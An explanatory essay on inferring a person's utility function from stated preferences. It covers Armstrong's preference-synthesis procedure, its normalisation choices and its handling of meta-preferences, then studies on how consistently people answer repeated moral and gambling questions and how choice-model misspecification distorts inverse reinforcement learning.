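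A weight in the formula sets both the size of the gap and how much the preference counts when preferences conflict. Armstrong concedes that these could differ in principle, but thinks that in people they usually go together. When they don't, the formula can get the gap wrong. Suppose Carla is quite sure that apples are only 0.1 better than cherries, and her other weights are still 1. The formula gives this preference little influence and puts the gap at 1.68. If the judgement counted as much as the others, the gap would be 0.73. An analyst can avoid this mistake by recording a person's confidence separately.

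### The sorting robot's numbers

The robot has three preferences about where a red cube should go. It prefers the red-cube bin to the blue-egg bin with weight 20, the red-cube bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the blue-egg bin with weight 12. If putting the cube on the floor has utility 0, the two weights of 12 suggest a utility of 12 for the red-cube bin and −12 for the blue-egg bin. But the gap between the bins would then be 24, while the direct comparison gives 20.

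Since the two smaller weights are equal, the best fit is symmetrical. Let r be the utility of the right bin and −r that of the wrong one. Writing a for the largest weight and b for the other two, the analyst minimises

a(a − 2r)² + 2b(b − r)²

Setting the slope to zero gives a(a − 2r) + b(b − r) = 0, which rearranges to

r = (a² + b²) / (2a + b)

For red cubes, r = (400 + 144) / 52 = 10.46. This lies between the 10 that the direct comparison implies and the 12 that the comparisons with the floor imply. It is closer to 10 because the direct comparison has the larger weight, and because a change in r changes the gap between the bins twice as fast as the gap between either bin and the floor.

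The robot cares less about blue eggs, so each of the three weights is 3 lower. With weights of 17, 9 and 9, r = (289 + 81) / 43 = 8.60.

### When a comparison is missing

The robot also has preferences about the conveyor belt that brings the objects in. It dislikes each step an object moves to the right, because the belt eventually carries the object out of the room. It also weakly prefers a red cube to be on the floor rather than on the belt. For blue eggs, the analyst again subtracts 3 from the weight, but the result would be negative, which a weight can't be, so the preference disappears.

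The robot still ranks the positions along the belt, and it still ranks the bins and the floor, but none of its preferences now compare eggs on the belt with eggs anywhere else. Armstrong's procedure gives each of these two sets of outcomes an average utility of zero.

For example, suppose the belt has four squares and each step to the right has a weight of 1.

| Position of a blue egg | What the procedure gives | What common sense suggests |
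|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0 | 0 |
| Belt, first square | 2 | 0 |
| Belt, second square | 1 | −1 |
| Belt, third square | 0 | −2 |
| Belt, fourth square | −1 | −3 |
| Out of the room | −2 | −4 |

The robot would now rather put an egg down at the start of the belt than on the floor, though that is not one of its partial preferences. Armstrong calls the values odd and notes that they seldom affect what the robot does, since it can usually lift an egg off the belt before the episode ends. They would matter if the robot were holding an egg at the last moment and could not reach a bin.

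For a person, the result could be much worse. A reader of an earlier version proposed two reasonable preferences: more social connection is better when everyone has food, water and shelter, and people living in extreme poverty are better off in a country with a good safety net. They concern different worlds, so nothing links them. If both have weight 1, the better world in each pair gets 0.5 and the worse gets −0.5. The synthesis then ranks extreme poverty with a safety net above a comfortable life without much social connection.

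When another reader asked why unlinked sets should have equal averages, Armstrong answered that the available data don't distinguish between them. That is a fair reason for having no opinion about how the sets compare, but the procedure still gives them definite relative values. The final function doesn't show which numbers come from the person's preferences and which from the default.

A computer can find the unlinked sets before calculating any utilities, and one question is enough to connect two sets. If there are 50 sets, 49 well-chosen questions will link them all. The analyst should give the answers to those questions extra checking, because an error in a single link moves every outcome in a set up or down. If the person can't compare the sets at all, the analyst should leave the gap open instead of filling it with an average.

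### Matching scales

If a preference compares only two outcomes, its weight is the utility gap between them. A preference that ranks a hundred outcomes has many gaps, so the analyst must choose what a weight of 1 refers to, such as the gap between the best outcome and the worst, or between the best and the average. The analyst then normalises each preference by scaling its utilities so that the chosen measure of spread equals 1, multiplies the scaled utilities by the preference's weight, and adds the results across preferences.

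Armstrong illustrates the choice with a world of 100 people. One preference is that the more people smile, the better, so each extra smile adds 2 points. The other is that it becomes creepy when almost everybody smiles, so each smile beyond the 94th takes away 2 points.

The best compromise is 94 smiling people if the dislike of creepiness has enough weight, and all 100 otherwise. The table gives the weight needed for 94 to be best when the wish for more smiles has a weight of 1. Armstrong uses mean-max normalisation in this example.

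| Method | What it sets to 1 | Spread for more smiles | Spread for creepiness | Weight needed for 94 to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-max | Best minus average | 100 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Variance | Standard deviation | 58.3 | 1.85 | 0.032 |
| Min-max | Best minus worst | 200 | 12 | 0.060 |

If the dislike of creepiness has a weight of 0.02, mean-max selects the world with 94 smiles, while the other two methods select the world with 100. The person's preferences and weights are the same in each case.

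Mean-max gives a lot of influence to preferences that rule out a few outcomes and don't distinguish between the rest. Armstrong thinks this is reasonable. A person who avoids one terrible world out of 101 can still use their other preferences to choose among the remaining 100, but a person who insists on one perfect world has no choice left. If both preferences are reversed, so that smiles are bad but near-universal smiling is good, the preference for near-universal smiling needs a weight of more than 1.93 to override the other.

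The method also depends on how the analyst counts the options. Suppose tea has utility 1 and water 0. The average is 0.5, so the best option is 0.5 above average. If the analyst counts a second, identical cup of tea as a separate option, the average rises to 0.67 and the gap shrinks to 0.33. After normalisation, the preference for tea then counts for 50% more.

*Best utility normalisation method to date* proposes replacing the average with a "random dictator", which picks one preference at random and does whatever that preference ranks highest. Duplicate options and absurd options that no preference favours then have no effect, but similar preferences reinforce each other. Suppose nine preferences favour one of two options and a tenth favours the other, all with equal weight. The random dictator chooses the majority's option 90% of the time, so the gap between the best outcome and the dictator's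 expected result is only 0.1 for each of the nine, but 0.9 for the tenth. Dividing each preference by its gap gives the majority 81 times the influence of the minority, instead of nine times. Failing to group nearly identical preferences beforehand would make this worse.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for normalising the variance as the most plausible way to give every person or moral theory an equal say. Armstrong and several colleagues compared the methods, and he worries that irrelevant details can affect the variance. For example, someone choosing between tea and water might first notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, with equal chances. They now have four plans instead of two, because they could choose a different drink for each colour. The plans have expected utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so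 the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and normalising gives the preference for tea 41% more weight than it had without the star.

Min-max avoids the problems with both the identical cups and the star. Armstrong still prefers the idea behind mean-max, because he doubts that the worst possible outcome should affect how much a preference counts. None of the methods has an overwhelming case, which is a good reason not to rely on any of them to settle an important conflict.

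The alternative is to ask the person. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* says the ideal is to copy how people trade off their preferences instead of deciding it for them. Suppose someone finds a world with all 100 people smiling as good as one with 70. The good from the 30 extra smiles must then equal the harm from the six beyond the 94th, which are creepy, so each creepy smile does five times as much harm as an ordinary smile does good. The best number of smiles is therefore 94, and no normalisation is needed to find it.

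Another approach is to measure every preference in a common unit, such as how many dollars a person would pay to satisfy it. A participant in one discussion of Armstrong's work said the unit could just as well be chickens. The choice matters if the unit's value differs between the person's preferences, as the value of chickens would for someone who cares about animal welfare.

Trade-offs also change with circumstances, since a person with many friends and little money will trade one for the other at a different rate from someone in the opposite position. To learn these rates, the analyst has to ask about situations far from the person's own life, where their answers are less reliable. A reader of *Full toy model for preference learning* added that people struggle to use a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, often without realising it. Direct questions are therefore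 best for familiar trade-offs between values of similar size, and normalisation is a fallback for the rest.

### Preferences about oneself

Some preferences concern the person's own part in an outcome. Armstrong wants to understand black holes himself, which is different from wanting some human to understand them. He calls these identity preferences and thinks they may be more fragile than preferences about the world. If all preferences were simply added together, a large enough gain elsewhere could override them.

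He adds a second robot to his example to show what might replace the sum. Before work begins, the first robot says it doesn't care which of them sorts the objects. Halfway through, if it has fallen behind, it turns out to care a great deal about who sorts them. Once it has caught up, it no longer minds who sorts the next object.

A function with this pattern is the smaller of the robot's own total and the average of the two totals. If the robot has 20 points and its colleague has 40, the function equals 20. Ten more points for the robot raise it to 30, while ten more for the colleague leave it at 20. If the robot has 40 points and its colleague has 20, the function equals 30, and ten more points for either robot raise it to 35. Armstrong uses a smoothed minimum so that the attitude changes gradually.

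The analyst must still decide whether to trust what the robot said beforehand or how it felt halfway through. Without guidance, the designer sets a default. But the robot may have a meta-preference for using its future attitudes because it mistakenly believes they will match its present ones. The synthesis can then follow the meta-preference while correcting that belief.

### Preferences about preferences

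Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences before the analyst fits the utility function. If several meta-preferences affect the same weight, the analyst first combines them, just as they would combine ordinary preferences.

The robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter removes both belt preferences because its weight is larger than either of theirs. If each step to the right has a weight of 1, the belt utilities in the earlier table range from 2 to −2. A meta-preference with a weight of 2 is enough to remove them all, even though they differ by as much as 4. The absurd values for blue eggs also disappear, but only by luck, because nothing in the procedure identified them as absurd.

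The wish to treat cubes and eggs alike has a weight of 1, so it lowers each red-cube weight by 1 and raises each blue-egg weight by 1. The same formula gives new utilities of (361 + 121) / 49 = 9.84 for cubes and (324 + 100) / 46 = 9.22 for eggs.

| | Weights before | Utility before | Weights after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | 20, 12, 12 | 10.46 | 19, 11, 11 | 9.84 |
| Blue eggs | 17, 9, 9 | 8.60 | 18, 10, 10 | 9.22 |

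The difference in utility between cubes and eggs shrinks by two-thirds. If the robot had time to sort either five cubes or six eggs, it would have chosen the cubes before the change but would now choose the eggs. A weight of 1.5 or more would have made the two utilities equal.

A person can also have preferences about how their preferences are combined. Armstrong's example is a wish to reduce every weight by its standard deviation, so that preferences count for less when the answers vary. If the red-cube weights of 19, 11 and 11 had standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1, they would fall to 17, 10 and 10, and the utility would drop from 9.84 to 8.84. The procedure combines the old and new results, using the weight of this wish and a default weight for the standard method. The robot has no preference about the default weight, so the designer has to choose it.

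Armstrong allows meta-preferences about how the synthesis works, such as "simple preferences should get extra weight", but not ones about its result, such as "the final function should be simple". He also requires them to be ordered, so that each can affect only those below it. Otherwise, a meta-preference could change its own weight.

Suppose someone wants to give extra weight to all simple preferences, and this wish is itself a simple preference with an initial weight of 2. Each round of the calculation adds the wish's current weight to the initial weight of every simple preference, including the wish itself. Its weight becomes 4, then 6, and keeps growing. If the wish is instead to penalise simple preferences, each round subtracts its current weight. Its weight falls from 2 to 0, which removes the penalty, so the weight returns to 2. A weight of 1 would be consistent, since 2 − 1 = 1,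 but repeating the calculation from 2 never reaches it.

The order prevents these loops by excluding preferences that refer to themselves. Armstrong expects logicians could deal with the purely formal paradoxes. He worries more about the common wish to reject any values that somebody else imposes, because that wish applies to every function the synthesis could produce.

Even an ordinary meta-preference can be hard to interpret. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner describes a smoker who would rather not want to smoke. He notes that this wish can mean more than one thing, because people's preferences aren't written out in their heads like a computer program. For instance, an analyst could treat the wish as a reason to reduce the weight of the craving, or as a separate preference against smoking. If the craving has a weight of 2 and the meta-preference a weight of 3, the first reading reduces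 the craving to zero and leaves the smoker indifferent. The second gives smoking a utility of −1, so the smoker should quit.

Many meta-preferences are also conditional, like the wish to believe any theory that one finds convincing. *Conditional meta preferences* gives the example of wanting to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. Someone might also want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but only until most of their friends give it up. An analyst would need to know what the person will hear and whom they will meet before deciding which of these wishes applies.

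It is also unclear how many meta-preferences people have. In an online discussion, one participant doubted that most people have more than two levels of preferences. For example, when people who trust markets to solve everything have to think about global warming, they often seem to go by their feelings and their social group rather than by any principle for resolving such conflicts. Another participant said this did not match their experience. Neither had data. If the first participant is right, the default procedure will resolve most of a person's conflicts, and the designer's choices will matter more than Armstrong hopes.

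*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises the separate worry that people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if anyone followed them. Giving ordinary preferences more weight than meta-preferences would limit the damage. But this would be the wrong correction for the many people who want their principles to override their impulses.

According to the same commentary, Armstrong designed too much of the procedure by hand. It compares his approach to early image recognition, in which researchers specified the important features and were eventually outperformed by large models that learned them from data. A learned synthesis might handle conflicts that no designer foresaw, but its errors would probably be harder to trace. Armstrong could explain why blue eggs had positive values on the belt because he could follow every step of the calculation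 back to the missing comparison.

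## How steady are a person's answers?

If Anna would have answered many of the questions differently last Tuesday, the same synthesis would have given her a different utility function. Researchers measure how often people's answers change by asking them the same questions several times.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people online for a first study and 82 for a second. They showed participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. They asked each participant to complete ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks.

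Six of the questions appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the list of features so that people would be less likely to notice the repeats. They intended three of the six questions to be easy and three to divide opinion. In the second study, participants chose Patient A in this pair 63% of the time:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
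|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that matched their most common answer. Stability was about 99% for the easy questions, 86–88% for the controversial questions in the second study, and 90% for the only question in the first study that turned out to be controversial. People therefore gave something other than their usual answer to these four controversial questions 10–14% of the time, although the study's abstract gives a range of 10–18%. Some people split their answers to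 a controversial question evenly, while others never changed. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answers to all six questions every time.

Carelessness does not explain the inconsistent answers well. After each choice in the second study, a window showed which patient the participant had chosen and offered a chance to go back, but participants did so less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. On one question, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

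The more likely explanation is that the choices were close. The researchers fitted a logit model to each person's answers and found that people were steadier when their own model scored the two patients further apart. Boerstler and colleagues point out that wavering on close choices still matters to the patients, who are not indifferent to who gets the kidney, even though the person choosing loses little utility by picking either. An analyst can't simply avoid close choices either, because they are the most informative.

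The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

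The simulated person always decided the same way and made no response errors, but their models still disagreed about 12% of the time because each was fitted to so few answers. Real people's models disagreed in a further 7–9% of cases. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next, but random response errors alone would also make real people's models disagree more.

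People probably agree with themselves more than with strangers by a wider margin than the slight one in the table. The models of different people used up to ten times as many answers and so contained less estimation error. If those models had also used one session each, they would probably have agreed less.

### A change of mind or noise?

The analyst should give Anna's new answers more weight if she has changed her mind, but average all her answers if they are only noisy. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in a larger kidney study. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average.

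The patients now had eight features, and the six repeated questions ranged from easy, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other, to hard, with four favouring each. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on the harder questions. The researchers also judged how close each choice was for a person, using only that person's answers to the other questions. This was a fairer test than the earlier one, in which the repeated answers had helped to fit the model. Participants again changed their answers more often when the choice was close.

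Keswani and colleagues used two measures. The first was the stability of the answers to the repeated questions. The second was how well the models fitted to a person's successive sessions agreed, after allowing for agreement by chance. They split the participants at the median of each measure:

| | Stable model | Shifting model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

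The 55 people with unstable answers but a stable model seem to have kept the same priorities even as their answers varied. People with stable answers, whether or not their models shifted, tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures gave the features quite different weights from one session to the next.

The two measures overlap. If someone's answers are noisy, a model fitted to 60 of them will shift between sessions even when the person's priorities stay the same. The group of 153 probably includes both people whose priorities changed and people whose answers were only noisy.

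The time between sessions provides better evidence, because random errors should be as common after two days as after ten, while real changes should accumulate. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. For the group of 153, a model fitted to one session also made more mistakes in predicting later answers, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions tested. Some people's priorities therefore probably changed within two weeks, but most of the instability looks like random error.

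Even when a change is real, the analyst has to decide whether it should count. People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and wanted to finish. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and suggest also asking people for their reasons. Asking has limits, though, because when participants described their decisions at the end of the study, those with the most stable answers tended to name more features than their choices reflected.

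### Repeated gambles

With gambles, researchers can pay people according to their choices, so the answers have consequences. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) analysed the choices of 155 people who saw the same pairs of gambles four times in one session. Two answers from the same person to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people saw each pair 12 times over three days in one week, and their answers matched 76.0% of the time. Showing the pairs in the same order each time made no difference, so the preceding questions do not seem to have caused the variation.

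These results fall within the 75–85% range that Chen and Liu give for the consistency of risky choices. They attribute the range to an experiment by the economist John Hey, *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001), but Spicer and colleagues report that Hey's participants were consistent 89.8% of the time. Hey's figure may be higher partly because it comes from comparing only adjacent rounds, and answers match less often when more rounds separate them. The 75–85% range is still a reasonable summary of the later experiments, including one by Glöckner and Pachur in 2012 that found 79% consistency.

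Hey found that the noise in people's answers faded with repetition for some and remained high for others. In both of Spicer and colleagues' experiments, people also became more consistent with practice. Some models of choice assume that practice removes errors and reveals a person's true preferences.

What participants chose suggests otherwise. In the first experiment, they became slightly less likely to choose the gamble with the higher average payout, and there was no reliable change in how well a utility function estimated for each person fitted their choices. With each round, however, they became about two percentage points more likely to pick the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. A person who adopts this shortcut becomes easier to predict, but their answers no longer show how much extra risk they would accept for a larger prize. An analyst who waits for the answers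 to settle may therefore measure the shortcut instead of the person's utility function.

### The limit on accuracy

Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any model of a person can appear to be. Suppose Anna gives her usual answer to a question with probability p, and each answer is independent of the others. Two answers match if both are her usual answer or neither is, so the chance of a match is

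p² + (1 − p)²

If Anna's answers match 85% of the time, then the probability that she gives her usual answer is p = (1 + √(2 × 0.85 − 1)) / 2 = 0.918. Even a perfect model of Anna can be right at most 91.8% of the time, by always predicting her usual answer.

This calculation assumes that she wavers equally on every question. Suppose she always gives the same answer to 70% of the questions and answers the other 30% at random. Her answers still match 85% of the time, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, but the best possible model is right only 85% of the time. Every other pattern of wavering gives a limit on the model's accuracy between these two.

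| How often two answers match | Lowest possible limit on accuracy | Highest possible limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 85% | 85% | 91.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 75% | 75% | 85.4% |

The kidney studies directly measured p, how often a person gives their usual answer, so their figures look higher than those for gambles, which measure how often two answers to the same question match. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give matching answers only 76% of the time, the rate in Spicer and colleagues' second experiment.

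The limit helps identify models whose predictions seem too good. *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* reports that some models of choices between described gambles match people's choices better than people match their own. It treats this precision as suspicious because human preferences are noisy. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) makes a similar argument, citing work by Fudenberg and colleagues showing that no model can predict a person's valuation of a gamble better than a table of their past valuations of it.

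But a model can legitimately match Anna's answers more often than she does. Suppose she gives the same answer 85% of the time when she is asked a question again. A table with one past answer to each question would then predict her new answers correctly 85% of the time. Some of those past answers may have been unusual for her. A table with many past answers to each question would show her usual ones, and could be right up to 91.8% of the time. So a model could score 90% without any mistake in the analysis, but a score of 95% on a large set of new answers would suggest a mistake.

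Averages over many people can be far more predictable than individuals. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people chose one lottery from each of 91 pairs twice, at different times. For more than half of the pairs, over 30% of people changed their answer, but the majority's choice changed for only four pairs. If 30% of people switch on a pair, no model can predict more than about 82% of the individual answers to it, although a model can predict the majority's choice almost perfectly. A high score on group data is therefore weak evidence of how well an analyst can estimate one person's utility function.

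A low score doesn't necessarily mean that V_H is wrong. If Anna finds two films equally good and picks between them at random, a model that gives them the same utility is right, yet it predicts only about half of her choices between them. Analysts should therefore repeat some questions to estimate how well any model could predict a person's answers, and compare the model's score with that limit instead of with 100%.

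### Preferences constructed on the spot

The idea of response error assumes that a person has a preference that their answers sometimes fail to reflect. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff argued that people often have no such preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever comes to mind. The way the analyst asks would then partly determine the answer. The social security experiment fits this view, because an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for chocolate and wine.

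Changing the type of question can also reverse a person's ranking. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes a typical experiment in which people choose between a safe gamble and a risky one and also put a price on each. Many choose the safe gamble but give the risky one a higher price. For example, Anna might prefer a 90% chance of $10 to a 10% chance of $100, but price the first gamble at $8 and the second at $12. Her choice implies that the first gamble has more utility, but her prices imply the opposite, so no single utility function fits both.

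Random errors could produce some of these reversals and make them look systematic, even if a person's preference never changes. Suppose Anna prefers the safe gamble and chooses it 90% of the time. She finds prices harder to judge, so she prices the safe gamble higher only 60% of the time. She will then choose the safe gamble but price the risky one higher 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and choose the risky gamble but price the safe one higher only 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6).

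The analyst can test this explanation by repeating both tasks. If Anna usually chooses the safe gamble but usually prices the risky one higher, errors that are equally likely in either direction cannot fully explain the mismatch. The analyst would then have to decide whether to give more weight to her choices or her prices.

Armstrong describes constructing a preference when he ranked ten *Star Wars* films. He was already sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* was very good and *The Phantom Menace* was terrible. He found it easy to compare *A New Hope* with *The Force Awakens* because he considered them essentially the same film. He had no existing ranking for the rest, and he thought the one he made would have been substantially different at another time or in another mood.

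His ranking of the films depended on which criteria he used. *Rogue One* would have ranked higher if he had emphasised its exciting story or its portrayal of the cost of war, and lower if he had emphasised emotional arcs. He compared some films in pairs and tried to remove the circular preferences that resulted. Two comparisons ended as ties or near-ties, mainly because he had placed the films relative to others and then could not compare them with each other.

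Armstrong's audience also affected his ranking. He really liked *The Rise of Skywalker* but felt he could not justify putting it above *A New Hope*, so he ranked them equally. An analyst could treat this as a distortion caused by publishing the list, or as Armstrong's genuine meta-preference for criteria he could defend. Armstrong was unsure whether his meta-preferences were genuine. One reader doubted that people have systematic meta-preferences, rather than a few statistical regularities in their choices.

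Armstrong saw the exercise as evidence that people construct their preference orderings, and that this process has no single clear outcome. It is only one account, on a trivial subject, by someone who had already proposed the theory. But the result resembles those of the kidney studies, in which people answered easy questions almost the same way every time and wavered on close ones.

Armstrong expects an AI system to consider his views at different times and in different moods, and so to do better than he did. Averaging over many moods and wordings would make the ranking steadier, but the average would still depend on which moods and wordings the system included. If half of the questions emphasised emotional arcs, *Rogue One* would rank lower than if only a tenth did.

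### How long to keep asking

An analyst must also decide how long to spend collecting answers. Anna's mood may affect all the answers she gives in one afternoon, but her preferences may change if she answers over several months.

Suppose the analyst has 20 answers from H about how much H would pay for a small violin. H's mood shifts all of a day's answers up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1. Each answer also has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 2. H is growing fonder of violins, so the underlying price rises by 0.05 a day. The last column shows how far the average answer falls below the underlying price on the final day.

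| Schedule | Typical error from mood and random errors | Error from the changing price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answers in one day | 1.10 | 0 |
| 4 answers a day for 5 days | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1 answer a day for 20 days | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 answer a week for 20 weeks | 0.50 | 3.3 |

The five-day schedule is the most accurate overall. Spreading the questions over more days averages out more moods, but each extra day helps less than the one before, while the error from the changing price keeps growing. Armstrong's pace of about one question a week would be the least accurate of the four in this example. If the price didn't change, it would be as accurate as one answer a day.

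Moods may matter less than this example assumes. In Spicer and colleagues' second experiment, answers from the same day were no more likely to match than answers from different days, once the researchers allowed for the number of rounds between them. If daily moods had strongly affected the choices, answers from the same day should have matched more often. The experiment included only 28 people and used gambles for money, so moods could still affect other kinds of preferences.

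The analyst could correct for gradual change by fitting a trend or by giving recent answers more weight. Keswani and colleagues describe a method by Son and colleagues that gives recent answers more weight, and consider such methods suitable when a person has a good reason for the change. If the recent answers only reflect a bad week, weighting them more makes the estimate worse.

A longer period also gives other people, including the questioner, more time to influence the answers. Armstrong defines U_H by the person as they are at about the time the questioning begins, so he would count later changes as errors even if the person welcomed them. In the violin example, the average answer is above the first day's price and below the last day's by the same amount. An analyst would have to lower the average to estimate the person's initial views, or raise it by the same amount to estimate their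 latest ones. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preferences, their later ones or some combination. More answers would show how the preferences changed, but the analyst would still have to choose which period the estimate should describe.

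## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

Averaging many answers reduces the effect of moods and careless mistakes. It doesn't correct the error from a misspecified choice model, because that error affects the interpretation of every answer in the same way. Suppose $400 has a utility of 0.42 for Ben, but the analyst's model turns his answers into numbers that scatter around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging more answers brings the estimate closer to 0.5, which is 0.08 too high.

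| Answers | Typical random error in the average | Range the analyst would report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

The range still includes the true value after four answers but not after 25, and further answers only make the analyst more confident in a wrong number. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives separate terms for the error from having too few comparisons and the error from an inexact model of the situation. The second error shrinks only if that model improves.

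### Correcting answers to gambles

Ben's error could arise from a standard gamble in which he finds a sure $400 as good as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. The method then gives $400 a utility of 0.5, assuming that Ben weighs outcomes by their stated probabilities.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose, assumes that they don't. It replaces each probability with a decision weight. On one common curve, people give small chances too much weight and larger ones too little:

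| Stated chance of winning | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.71 |

If Ben follows this curve, the gamble is worth 0.42 to him, and so is the $400.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed correcting utility estimates for biases in people's answers. They use expected utility to work out what a person should choose, but don't assume that people follow it when they answer questions. They recommend the corrected utilities when the analyst can't talk through the biases with the person.

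The correction can change the advice. Suppose Ben must choose between $400 for certain and a 45% chance of $1,000. The uncorrected utility of $400 is 0.5, so he should take the money. The corrected utility is 0.42, so he should gamble. On his own, Ben would take the money, because he gives a 45% chance a weight of only about 0.40. Advising him to gamble is justified only if this underweighting is a mistake. If Ben understands the odds and hates uncertainty, the analyst has removed a real preference.

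The curve must also fit Ben. If he treats a 50% chance as 50%, the correction introduces an error of 0.08 instead of removing one.

The estimate also depends on the starting point the analyst assumes for Ben. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and losses count for more. Suppose Ben thinks of the $400 as already his, and let its utility be u. The gamble then offers him an equal chance of gaining 1 − u or losing u. If losses count twice as much as gains and both chances have the same weight, he finds the options equally good when 1 − u = 2u, so u is 0.33. The same answer has now produced utilities of 0.5, 0.42 and 0.33 under different assumptions. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* extends this approach to questions about health and lets the starting point differ between types of question, so the analyst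 has to choose one for each type.

The best evidence for such corrections comes from asking about the same outcome in two ways. An analyst can fix the sure sum and adjust the probability, or fix the probability and adjust the sure sum. Under expected utility, both methods should give the same results, but the results differ systematically. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, their corrections removed the differences.

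Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, obtained a similar result. They valued three states of poor health using standard gambles and time trade-offs, in which people say how many years of good health would be as good as a longer life in poor health. They measured how their own participants weighted probabilities and losses, instead of borrowing a curve, and used these measurements to correct the values. The two methods gave significantly different values before the correction but not after it. This is good evidence that the biases are real, but weaker evidence that the corrected values are right, since both methods could still share an error.

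### Which errors are harmless?

Analysts who infer goals from behaviour face the same problem with fewer safeguards, because they can't reword the question. In machine learning, this kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. The analyst watches a person make a series of decisions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot reveal the reward function without an assumed choice model, so it matters how wrong that model can be.

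Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this question for several standard models. They assumed unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model. They showed that an analyst who uses the logit formula, extended to series of decisions, will correctly identify the best course of action if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if the person's choices don't otherwise follow the formula.

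For example, Anna can travel to work by bus, taxi or on foot. She walks more often than she would like, out of habit.

| | Bus | Taxi | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's true utility | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| How often she chooses it | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Gap below the bus that the formula infers, in noise units | 0 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The analyst correctly concludes that Anna likes the bus best. But the analyst wrongly ranks walking above the taxi, so an assistant that relied on the estimate would make her walk during a bus strike.

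To get the whole ranking right, the analyst needs much more. Anna must follow the formula exactly, and the analyst can safely be wrong only about the noise level σ. If the analyst assumes a σ twice as large as the real one, every estimated gap doubles and the ranking stays the same. This seems to conflict with Chen and Liu's simulations, in which a wrong σ ruined the estimate. But they fixed the ends of the utility curve at 0 and 1, so the estimated gaps could not all grow or shrink to offset the error.

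An analyst who assumes that people never make mistakes has to treat every choice as optimal. If Anna usually takes the bus to work but walks even once, the analyst has to conclude that walking is as good for her as taking the bus.

People who are still learning to choose well cause a similar difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can discover only which action such a person prefers in each situation, not how the other actions compare. A perfect learner soon stops trying inferior options, so an observer can learn more from someone whose mistakes follow a known pattern than from someone who makes none.

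### How small errors become large ones

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far an estimate could be from the truth, whereas the work described so far classified it only as equivalent to the truth or not. For the logit model, they showed that the estimate is guaranteed to be nearly right only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with nearly the same goals. Behaviour close to the prediction is not enough, because people with opposite goals can behave almost identically.

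Chen and Liu's simulated decision-maker would choose $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Someone equally noisy who preferred nothing would choose the money 47.5% of the time. A habit that shifted choices by just over five percentage points, such as a tendency to pick the option on the left, could make the decision-maker look as if it preferred nothing.

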